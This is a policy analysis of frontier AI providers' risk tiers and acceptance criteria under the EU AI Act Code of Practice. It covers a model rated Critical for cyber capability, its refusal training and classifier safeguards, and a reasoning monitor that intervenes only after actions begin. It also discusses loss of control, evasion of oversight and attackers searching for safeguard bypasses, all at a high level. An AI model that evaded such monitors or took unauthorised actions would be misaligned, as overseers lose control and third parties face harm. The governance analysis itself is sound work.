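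For sabotage, Anthropic's voluntary policy mainly commits it to study and disclose more about its models' abilities and tendencies and how they are monitored. That should give outsiders better information about the risk, but it would not stop a model from carrying out sabotage.

xAI has a numerical threshold for loss of control as well. The Future of Life Institute found that it was not tied to any particular threat scenario and had no specific safeguards attached, so a reader can't tell which path to harm a passing score is supposed to exclude.

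### Harmful manipulation

The published documents fall furthest short of the Code on manipulation. OpenAI's framework lists manipulation as a systemic risk and gives it a heading among the tiers, but does not define the tier. Under the heading, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that "this risk tier" may change substantially. Measure 3.4 requires estimates of the probability and severity of harm for every identified risk, but OpenAI currently makes them for the other three specified risks and not for manipulation.

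OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is often better for dealing with manipulation than testing it beforehand. A single persuasive message may look like ordinary political advocacy, and the signs of an influence campaign may appear only across many accounts. This is a reasonable argument about safeguards, but a company could still measure in experiments how much a model changes people's views, and set the tier that the Code requires at the level of influence that would lead it to strengthen its monitoring.

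The other companies have gone slightly further. Anthropic's first tier covers models that help people build the infrastructure for a manipulation campaign. Its second covers models that adapt their techniques and run the campaign themselves. Testers could look for this progression, but Anthropic also treats its approach as exploratory. Google has one critical level, also exploratory, for models whose manipulative abilities people could misuse to cause large-scale harm. A single level is sufficient until a model reaches it. xAI has published numerical thresholds only for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control.

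### What the public sees and what the AI Office sees

These gaps are in public documents, and the AI Office may hold fuller versions. It receives each Framework unredacted, but the summaries that signatories publish under Measure 10.2 may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

OpenAI's summary leaves out several things that the Code requires the company to give the AI Office. It does not list the safeguards needed at each tier or include a forecast of when OpenAI's models will reach the next tier, and it gives little detail about safety margins. The AI Office may also have a definition of the manipulation tier that is missing from the summary. If it does not, OpenAI has not fully complied with the Code.

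Some secrecy is justified. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. It shared the list only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). If the list were published, an attacker could use it to choose which problems to take to a model. That risk does not explain why a company would withhold the name of the person who can stop a release.

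California's SB 53 may have done more than the Code to make these tiers public. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes in detail how they handle catastrophic risk, and Anthropic and OpenAI each use one document for both SB 53 and the Code. A company that had to follow only the Code could publish much less.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, OpenAI gave its own account of how it follows EU rules in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). It pointed to its pre-release testing, system cards, work with outside experts and two frameworks. It said the frameworks help turn principles into practical decisions about risk assessment, safeguards and reporting.

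OpenAI's main example was cybersecurity. It described a programme that gives vetted defenders access to advanced models while trying to limit misuse, and its own work since May with EU and national cyber agencies. Restricting access could be one of the safeguards for a cyber tier, but OpenAI did not connect the programme to any tier or explain how it affects the decision that a risk is acceptable. The account does not go through the Code Measure by Measure or mention the missing definition for harmful manipulation.

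## What follows when a model reaches a provider's highest tier?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same rating, on 17 November. The Code allowed OpenAI to release both models if it had determined, with good reasons, that their risks were acceptable with safeguards in place. But the Code also requires providers to define a tier that the model has not reached, and OpenAI's announcements about Astra describe no level above Critical.

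### What "Critical" means and requires

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is Critical for cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them;
- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

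OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below Critical. The two levels differ mainly in when they require safeguards. At Critical, OpenAI needs them while it is still developing the model, because such a model could do damage during training or testing even without a malicious user.

These levels come from OpenAI's voluntary policy, not its framework under the Code. The framework's top tier for chemical and biological weapons appears to correspond to Critical. If its top cyber tier does too, both Astra models have reached that tier.

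### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the protections in the official release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. It gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

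Astra also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI warned that the model's training data might have included some of them. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after that data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws while completing it.

The security firm Irregular tested the model independently and gave a more reserved assessment. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that Astra had not succeeded against fully hardened targets.

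A less cautious company could have argued from this evidence that Astra was still at High, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI has described successful attacks on only two in any detail. OpenAI chose the higher rating, and the Code's safety margin should push providers in that direction.

Stronger evidence came on 1 December, in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the institute's hardest so far. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute had the network's design reviewed for security and did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and that an unrelated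 infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute wrote that the results "highlight a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026".

The network was easier to attack than a comparable real one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts its success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence, but only for this network.

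The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right way to test whether a model has reached a capability tier, since the tier describes what the model can do. But the test can't show how much risk remains when the safeguards are on, which the decision to release depends on.

### The safeguards and the limits on access

OpenAI planned for the risk that someone could misuse Astra to cause serious harm, or that the model could cause such harm itself through actions nobody had authorised.

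OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests that would misuse it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of prompts designed to trick models into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate is per prompt, but an attacker can try many prompts, so OpenAI also measured how often the model withstood every attempt in a series by attackers who adapted to its answers. It reported an improvement on that measure too.

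Both tests left out the safeguards around the model. In the released product, a fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking, biological weapons or chemical weapons, and a second model blocks the dangerous answers. OpenAI can also restrict or ban suspicious accounts, or switch them to a version of Astra that refuses more requests.

OpenAI started the general release with selected organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and business customers within days. It reserved the most advanced cyber work for a small group of testers at first, followed by vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

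With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an exploit, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. The model reaches the same tier in both cases, but the risk depends heavily on who can get Daybreak Blue. An attacker who took over a defender's account could bypass much of the protection, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security. Some limits remain even for these members. In a separate test of advanced cyber requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%.

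Riley (2026) reported on 5 November, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, that OpenAI had since added another version of Astra for vulnerability research. Under the Code, a new version with different safeguards or users could require OpenAI to update its Model Report.

A monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, and can pause or end the task. It runs while Astra works and does not approve each step beforehand, so OpenAI accepts that some harmful actions could happen before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from software developers, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the task.

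### Why OpenAI could still release the model

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may still release a model that has reached a tier if it has determined that the risks are acceptable with its safeguards and a safety margin.

According to OpenAI's public account, on 7 August, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Over the following weeks, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

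To reach that conclusion, OpenAI considered scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars. It searched for ways around the safeguards, found some new ones and took steps to block them. Four outside companies found no bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI still expects that some general method of bypassing the safeguards exists, and it aims to make finding one slow and expensive. That can be a reasonable basis for accepting a risk, but it depends on how much time and money attackers have, and a state agency may be willing to spend far more than a criminal group.

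The public documents do not contain the figures needed to check this. OpenAI does not estimate how likely a severe attack remains or how much damage it would do, and does not specify the margin it allowed for safeguards that fail. An internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to release, but only a summary is public.

The Model Reports on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are not public either, nor is any exchange between OpenAI and the AI Office about them. OpenAI chooses what to put in a system card and does not have to include everything the Code requires in a Model Report, so a system card is not a substitute. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Code's requirements for these releases.

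If OpenAI put each model on the EU market on its launch day and used the permitted delay, the full report on GPT-6 Astra was due by 24 September and the one on GPT-6.2 Astra is due by 8 December, a week after the institute published its results.

Those results could also matter for the first report. If OpenAI's justification relied on Irregular's finding that Astra had not beaten fully hardened targets, the AI Office could ask whether the justification still holds. The two findings are compatible, since Irregular attacked individual products and the institute tested a whole network, but companies may be less well protected than OpenAI assumed in its justification. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now.

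### Does OpenAI need a new cyber tier?

Measure 4.1 requires the tiers for each risk to include at least one "that has not been reached by the model". On the plain reading, a set of tiers that ends at Critical does not meet this requirement for either Astra model. An unreached tier for biological weapons does not change this, because the requirement applies to each risk separately.

The same tiers can be adequate for one model and inadequate for another. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, on 22 September and rated its cyber capability High, so the model had not yet reached the Critical tier. Eight weeks later its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, was also at Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

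OpenAI would have a weak argument if it replied that it needed an unreached tier only when it wrote its Framework, and that it had one then. The Measure refers to "the model" whose risks the provider is judging, and Measure 1.1 also requires providers to forecast when their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. Without a higher tier, a provider would have no defined level to forecast.

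OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on what the model can do, so it could not cite the public version's refusal of most dangerous requests as evidence that Astra falls below that tier. Refusal training is one of the safeguards that the rating required.

The Code sets no separate deadline for adding a tier, but the criteria must exist before the decision to release, so OpenAI needed the new tier by 3 September at the latest. There is a good case for an earlier date, because Measure 4.2 also covers development and OpenAI restarted a large, paused training run on 28 August. By then it had known for three weeks that Astra might be Critical, which was reason enough to reassess its Framework.

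If OpenAI had approved an updated Framework on the day of release, it would have had until 10 September to send it to the AI Office. OpenAI may have done this, or may already have had a higher tier in the unredacted Framework. If neither is true, it has fallen short of Measure 4.1, however good its safeguards are.

Based on Irregular's and the institute's tests, OpenAI could set the start of a new tier at success against the fully hardened products that Astra failed to break, or against a network whose defenders are actively responding. A tier that required a model to meet both Critical conditions would be less useful, because the institute's results suggest that Astra may already meet both.

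### A limit that moves with the model

Adding tiers as models advance lets a provider distinguish between models that may need different safeguards. When every new flagship is Critical, the label no longer separates a model that can break into an undefended network from one that can defeat a skilled security team. Defining the higher tier early also gives the provider time to build the safeguards for it. OpenAI was still strengthening its safeguards for Critical when Astra reached that tier, and had to delay the model.

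The objection is that whenever a model reaches the top tier, the provider can add a higher one and release the model with more safeguards, so no ability ever rules out a release. OpenAI launched Astra only 27 days after first warning about it. Someone who had taken Critical to mean "too dangerous to release" would reasonably feel that the limit had moved.

The Code allows a provider to add a tier above its highest one, because it does not require a tier for unacceptable risk and lets the provider decide whether risk is acceptable. A provider could answer objections to this by stating, for each new tier, which safeguards would have to work before release and what it would do if they failed. The Code's third draft would have required something close to this.

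A provider can add a tier above Critical without lowering its standards if it leaves the definition and safeguards for Critical unchanged. If it also relaxes those safeguards, a model that would have failed the old test can pass the new one. OpenAI used the same definition of Critical in its August warning and at the September launch, and it strengthened its safeguards in between.

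## Are the criteria measurable and strict enough?

Most published frameworks don't state how much risk the company will accept, and many describe their thresholds in words that two careful readers could apply differently. The evidence below comes from public documents and public tests, and the unredacted Frameworks that the AI Office holds may be more precise.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the voluntary frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from a scheme that adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A phrase like "we may consider" earns less than a firm commitment.

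The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI 16%. These seven companies have all signed the Code's safety chapter. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
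| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Acceptance criteria belong to risk analysis and evaluation, where combining the best provisions would still score only 39%. Almost every company scored below 10% for setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. The exceptions were Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%). No company expressed its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, put figures on severe harm but did not say what probability of it would be acceptable.

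Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, often because they relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift". OpenAI set one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that improves itself. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. No company scored above 10% for numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that no more than 1% of attempts to trick the model succeed. Without such a standard, a company that knows its model has reached a tier has no fixed test of whether its safeguards are good enough.

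These scores do not show that anyone has breached the Code. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and did not align it with the Code, which accepts qualitative estimates where they wanted numbers. They also scored older documents, so their results do not cover Anthropic's compliance framework, its 2026 policy, or the compliance document OpenAI published later. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework, which came third of the twelve. One of the researchers also led the proposal behind the criteria.

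The scores could also be too generous, because the researchers checked whether a framework contained a provision, not whether the provision was good. A company with a clear threshold set far too high would score well. The study is therefore better evidence of how measurable the criteria are than of how strict they are.

### Whether the usual tests fit the tiers

A clearly worded tier is of little use without a test for it. Companies publish benchmark scores with most new models, but the familiar benchmarks cover few of the abilities that matter for the Code.

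*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. An AI model did the sorting, after it was checked against 597 questions that experts had labelled. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

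More than 100,000 of the questions tested whether a model makes things up. Only 31 tested offensive hacking, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 tested autonomy. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, although these abilities are central to loss of control.

Prandi and colleagues classed 88% of the questions as relevant to harmful manipulation, but that figure includes questions about made-up answers and social bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, tested persuasion or deception directly.

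The study has a narrow scope. MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, supplied 59% of the sample. The researchers left out coding benchmarks and the specialised, often confidential tests that companies use for dangerous abilities. The hacking tests that OpenAI and Irregular ran on Astra are of this kind. The number of questions is also a poor guide to quality, because a few dozen realistic hacking tasks can reveal more than thousands of quiz questions.

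The results therefore show that a provider could not justify a cyber or loss-of-control tier with its scores on general benchmarks, and that outsiders have few common tests for comparing companies' tiers. They leave open whether providers can measure their own tiers.

### Why a capability threshold is not a risk threshold

A model's risk depends on its abilities, but also on who tries to misuse it, whether they get past its safeguards and how much damage they do. Even a perfect test would measure only the abilities, so the other factors have to be estimated with a risk model.

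Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's model is below the company's cyber tier. The company estimates a 2% chance each year that someone will use the model for a major attack, with average damage of €500 million. The expected damage is:

2% × €500 million = €10 million a year

An update then makes the model better at hacking but leaves it just below the tier. The chance of an attack rises to 5% and the average damage to €800 million:

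5% × €800 million = €40 million a year

The expected damage has quadrupled, but the model is still below the tier. If the company had also set a limit of €25 million a year, it would know that it could not release the update without further safeguards that cut the expected damage by at least 37.5%. The limit would also apply if the model stayed the same but the expected damage rose for another reason, such as a criminal group starting to use it.

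Limits on expected damage also have problems. A 0.004% chance of €1 trillion in damage also comes to €40 million a year, but few people would regard the two risks as equivalent. A good limit therefore has to set a maximum probability for each size of harm. The inputs may also be very uncertain. If the true chance of an attack could be anywhere between 0.5% and 20%, the expected damage is between €4 million and €160 million, and a company that wanted to release the update could choose a convenient figure from that range.

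Measure 4.1 lets a provider adopt such a limit alongside a capability threshold but does not require it to.

### The Oxford proposal for standard tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common approach based on expected harm. The memo came from an expert meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened while the Code was still in draft. It argued that capability tests can miss dangers in models with uneven abilities, and that such tests show only the minimum a model can do.

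Under the proposal, a tier would take the form "X% chance of Y harm". In the memo's example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are both acceptable, but a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm are not. Where nobody can estimate the numbers, risk managers would describe scenarios instead, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions as lower ones. They would use capability tiers only where scenarios did not work either. The final Code nearly reverses this order by making capabilities compulsory and risk estimates optional.

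Caputo and colleagues thought cyber risk was the best risk to quantify first. Security experts have long records of past attacks, and the memo predicted that AI would cause relatively minor cyber harms before major ones. That prediction looks less reassuring now, because the jump in the UK AI Security Institute's test results from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra left little time to learn from small incidents.

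The memo also describes a "risk budget". Evaluators would measure how much each safeguard reduces the risk and what it costs, and a company could choose any combination that brought the total risk down to an acceptable level. In the example above, the company could use identity checks, a better filter or both, as long as it achieved the 37.5% reduction. Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe the safeguards for each tier. The memo suggests this might work better while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk.

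A common scale would also let regulators add up the risks from different companies. If five companies each released a model at the €25 million limit, and the risks were separate, the expected damage would be €125 million a year even though every model had passed. Caputo and colleagues wanted governments and the public to decide how much of this combined risk to accept.

Some of the people behind this memo also worked on the scoring study, so the two are not independent support for numerical limits.

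### What nuclear power, aviation and medicine do

In older high-risk industries, government agencies commonly decide what level of risk is acceptable, and companies have to prove they meet it. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, compares nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines.

They report that the US nuclear regulator requires operators to keep the risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million. In aviation, the US regulator aims to keep critical system failures below one in a billion flight hours. People can work out what such figures mean and argue about them. For example, a country with 100 reactors at the core damage limit should expect one damaged core per century. Nobody could do such a calculation from the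 AI frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

The UK's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers. Operators must reduce risks as far as is economically and technically feasible, and argue in a safety case that going further would cost disproportionately more than it achieved. Companies under the Code also make their own arguments. But the nuclear regulator reviews each operator's argument and judges each plant individually, and nobody may operate a plant without a licence. A provider under the Code can release its model before the AI Office has judged its case.

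Medicines regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects, using evidence from clinical trials, and the balance can change as they learn more after launch. This method is harder to apply to AI misuse because a patient accepts a drug's risks in return for its benefits, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

The comparison has limits for nuclear power and aviation as well. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but an attacker looks for whatever the tests missed. Not all of the established industries started with strict rules, either. Behrens and Özcan mention that the United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several major failures.

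### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A company that sets a limit must also decide how much of the risk to attribute to its own model. Several companies look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond a baseline, such as the models already available.

Whether a model's risk is acceptable can depend entirely on the baseline. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model would bring serious cyberattacks to 20 a year and the company accepts at most three additional attacks.

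| Baseline | Attacks a year without the new model | Attacks added | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help from AI | 10 | 10 | Unacceptable |
| Only models that anyone can download | 16 | 4 | Unacceptable |
| All models on the market | 19 | 1 | Acceptable |

A limit on added risk is incomplete until the company has fixed the baseline for comparison. Otherwise, the company could loosen the limit without changing the number by comparing its model with a more dangerous set of alternatives.

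The last row is a sensible measure of what the company would achieve by withholding this one model. But if two companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero because attackers could switch to the other's model, even if withdrawing both would prevent many attacks. Downloadable models are a more defensible baseline because nobody can recall them, whereas a competitor might later withdraw its model or improve its safeguards.

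Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's framework commits the company to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under that wording, Meta might not have to stop developing a model that only matched a dangerous rival model.

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice* (2025) uses a marginal comparison, exempting a model from the security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. The exemption does not cover the rest of the chapter, so the provider must still decide whether the model's risks are acceptable.

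The AI Act may contain a marginal test of its own, because it defines systemic risk as "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) interprets this to mean that the most advanced models must increase a risk significantly more than less advanced models do. Under this reading, a risk that is high in absolute terms but roughly the same for both kinds of model would not count as systemic.

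That reading would not help a provider that points to an equally advanced competitor, because the comparison is with *less* advanced models, and both providers' models could exceed that baseline. The Code also requires every signatory to assess the four specified risks, whatever the comparison shows.

### The objection that providers set their own pass marks

Under the Code, the provider chooses the tier, any limit on risk and the baseline. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the AI Act leaves the companies that create systemic risk to do much of the work of defining it. He was writing about drafts of the Code, but the final text still lets providers set the level they must meet. Caputo and colleagues add that the pressure to cut corners will be greatest for the most capable models, which also pose the most risk.

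xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues, who report this, do not show that xAI removed the thresholds because of the results, but outsiders cannot rule that out.

Providers must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office, which is arguably hard to do for criteria chosen for convenience. But the public frameworks give little reason to rely on this, since no company scored above 50% for showing that its capability thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within its tolerance.

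Providers also have to keep their Frameworks at least state of the art, so if one company shows that a stricter provision is workable, its competitors will find it harder to claim that it isn't. The gap between the median score of 18% and the combined score of 54% suggests that companies could improve a good deal just by copying each other. But copying doesn't help where every company is weak. None of the twelve had a limit that combined probability with severity, so there was no example to follow.

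Another protection is that the AI Office sees every signatory's unredacted Framework and can compare criteria that the public never sees, though it needs experts to do this well. In their statement in the *Code of Practice*, the chairs and vice-chairs praised the technical staff the AI Office had hired but urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Without an official level of acceptable risk, these experts could tell that one company was more lenient than another, but they would have to argue about whether it was too lenient.

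A better defence of the Code's approach is that risk estimation is still immature. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on managing the risks of the most advanced AI. Caputo and colleagues, who favour numerical criteria, accept that the margins of error are too large for some risks, and that the severity of losing control of an AI system is especially hard to estimate. If the Commission set a maximum probability for loss of control today, the limit would be legally binding but based on a guess.

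This is a good argument against a common numerical limit, but a provider should still state its own limit in words. Meta scored 75% on the criterion for a qualitative risk tolerance because it listed the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Uncertainty also makes a release harder to justify, since a provider that cannot estimate a risk even roughly will struggle to show that the risk is acceptable. The Code's recitals endorse the precautionary principle when the data do not allow a complete risk assessment.

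### Fundamental rights

Strict criteria only help with the risks a provider assesses. The four compulsory risks largely omit fundamental rights, so a provider may conclude that, for example, large-scale discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model and set no acceptance criteria for it. Hacker and colleagues call this a "fundamental rights gap" and doubt that providers and the AI Office will give such risks much attention.

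Carey suggests that companies will favour risks they can quantify and model technically, and cites the demotion of fundamental rights in the drafts as an example. The benchmark counts don't fit this explanation well. Prandi and colleagues found about 56,000 questions on discriminatory bias and none on evading human oversight, yet the compulsory risks include loss of control but not discrimination. Nearly all of the bias questions came from one benchmark, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a situation is ambiguous, not what happens when thousands of employers use the same biased model.

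The AI Act's definition of systemic risk may better explain why the final Code does not list discrimination. Older and weaker models can discriminate too, so it is hard to call discrimination "specific" to the most advanced ones. Hacker and colleagues think the definition is mistaken, because a less advanced model in wide use can also do serious harm across society. The Code's drafters could not change the definition, but they could still have listed discrimination where advanced models make it worse, and their second draft did include it.

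Other EU laws cover part of the gap. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on fundamental rights. An employer that uses a model to screen job applicants is not such a platform, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules that cover this use.

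## How could the AI Office enforce the criteria?

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the AI Act, but not for breaching the Code. If a signatory releases a model that fails one of its own acceptance criteria, the AI Office can use that failure as evidence that the provider did not "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, as Article 55 requires. The AI Office would still have to show that the provider breached Article 55.

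Releasing a model that fails the provider's own criterion would be strong evidence against the provider, because it chose the criterion and told the AI Office that meeting it would keep the risk acceptable. But the provider could reply that its criterion was stricter than the law. Suppose the invented provider from the earlier sections, whose Framework allows at most three additional cyberattacks a year, estimated four and released the model anyway. Article 55 sets no numerical limit, so the AI Office would have to argue either that four attacks are too many or that a provider that disregards its own assessment has not mitigated the risk it found. The second argument is easier to make because it doesn't depend on an official level of acceptable risk.

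### Who can start a case

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, and many countries were slow to set them up. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. Providers of advanced models cannot benefit from these delays, though national authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers when their own investigations require it.

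Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors providers' compliance with the Act, including their adherence to "approved codes of practice" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 89*). The word "approved" raises the same doubt here as in Article 55(2), but the doubt matters little because the AI Office can monitor compliance with the Act either way.

Companies that build products on a model also have a right to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about Articles 53 to 55. These companies can see how a model behaves but normally don't see the Framework or the Model Report, so they are more likely to report a safeguard that doesn't work than a tier that moved. Someone inside the provider is better placed to report a moved tier. The AI Office has a whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's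 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Sending an alert requires a majority of the members, or at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of enforcement.

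### Documents and access to the model

The AI Office prefers to start informally. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, published by the European Commission, calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

The first formal power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information and the deadline, and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make a request on its behalf.

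Signatories already send the AI Office their Framework and Model Report, so its most useful requests would be for the documents behind them. For the invented provider's cyber tier, it could ask for dated test logs, earlier drafts of the Framework and the minutes of the meeting where the provider set a six-point safety margin. These would show whether the provider chose its method before or after it saw the score.

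If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office may test the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. As worded on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the article requires an earlier request for information only when the test is to assess compliance.

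The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for extensive access to evaluate a model, including its weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. It may also have to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which prevents it from learning their test questions and training the next model to pass them.

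This kind of access would let the AI Office test a model with its safeguards off, to see which tier it has reached, and then with them on, to see how much they help. It could check the 31% score in the invented example, or find that better tools raised it to 45%. But testing cannot establish whether 40% was the right threshold for the tier, because that depends on the provider's risk model, which would still be open to argument.

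The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. But the companies that know most about testing advanced models often get their income from the developers, so the Commission may have to accept less expertise to get more independence, or the reverse.

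### Ordering a provider to act

Article 93, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, lets the Commission request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

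These are requests in name only, because the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply.

The first item covers the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53 and the duty in Article 54 to appoint a representative in the EU, but it omits Article 55. On a literal reading, the Commission therefore cannot order a provider to add a missing tier or rewrite a vague one. It would have to evaluate the model first, and could then demand safeguards but not necessarily better criteria.

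Recital 164, the part of the preamble on enforcement, offers some support for a wider reading. It refers to providers' obligations in general and states that compliance "should be enforceable" through requests for measures (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 164*). The Future of Life Institute's overview and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) also describe the power as covering a provider's obligations, without mentioning the omission of Article 55. But a recital can only help to interpret an article, and "Articles 53 and 54" is hard to interpret as including Article 55.

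Oddly, the gap also makes it easier under the text for the Commission to demand a model's withdrawal than to demand a better misuse filter, because the third item has no condition about an evaluation. A court would probably still expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

### Commitments that become binding

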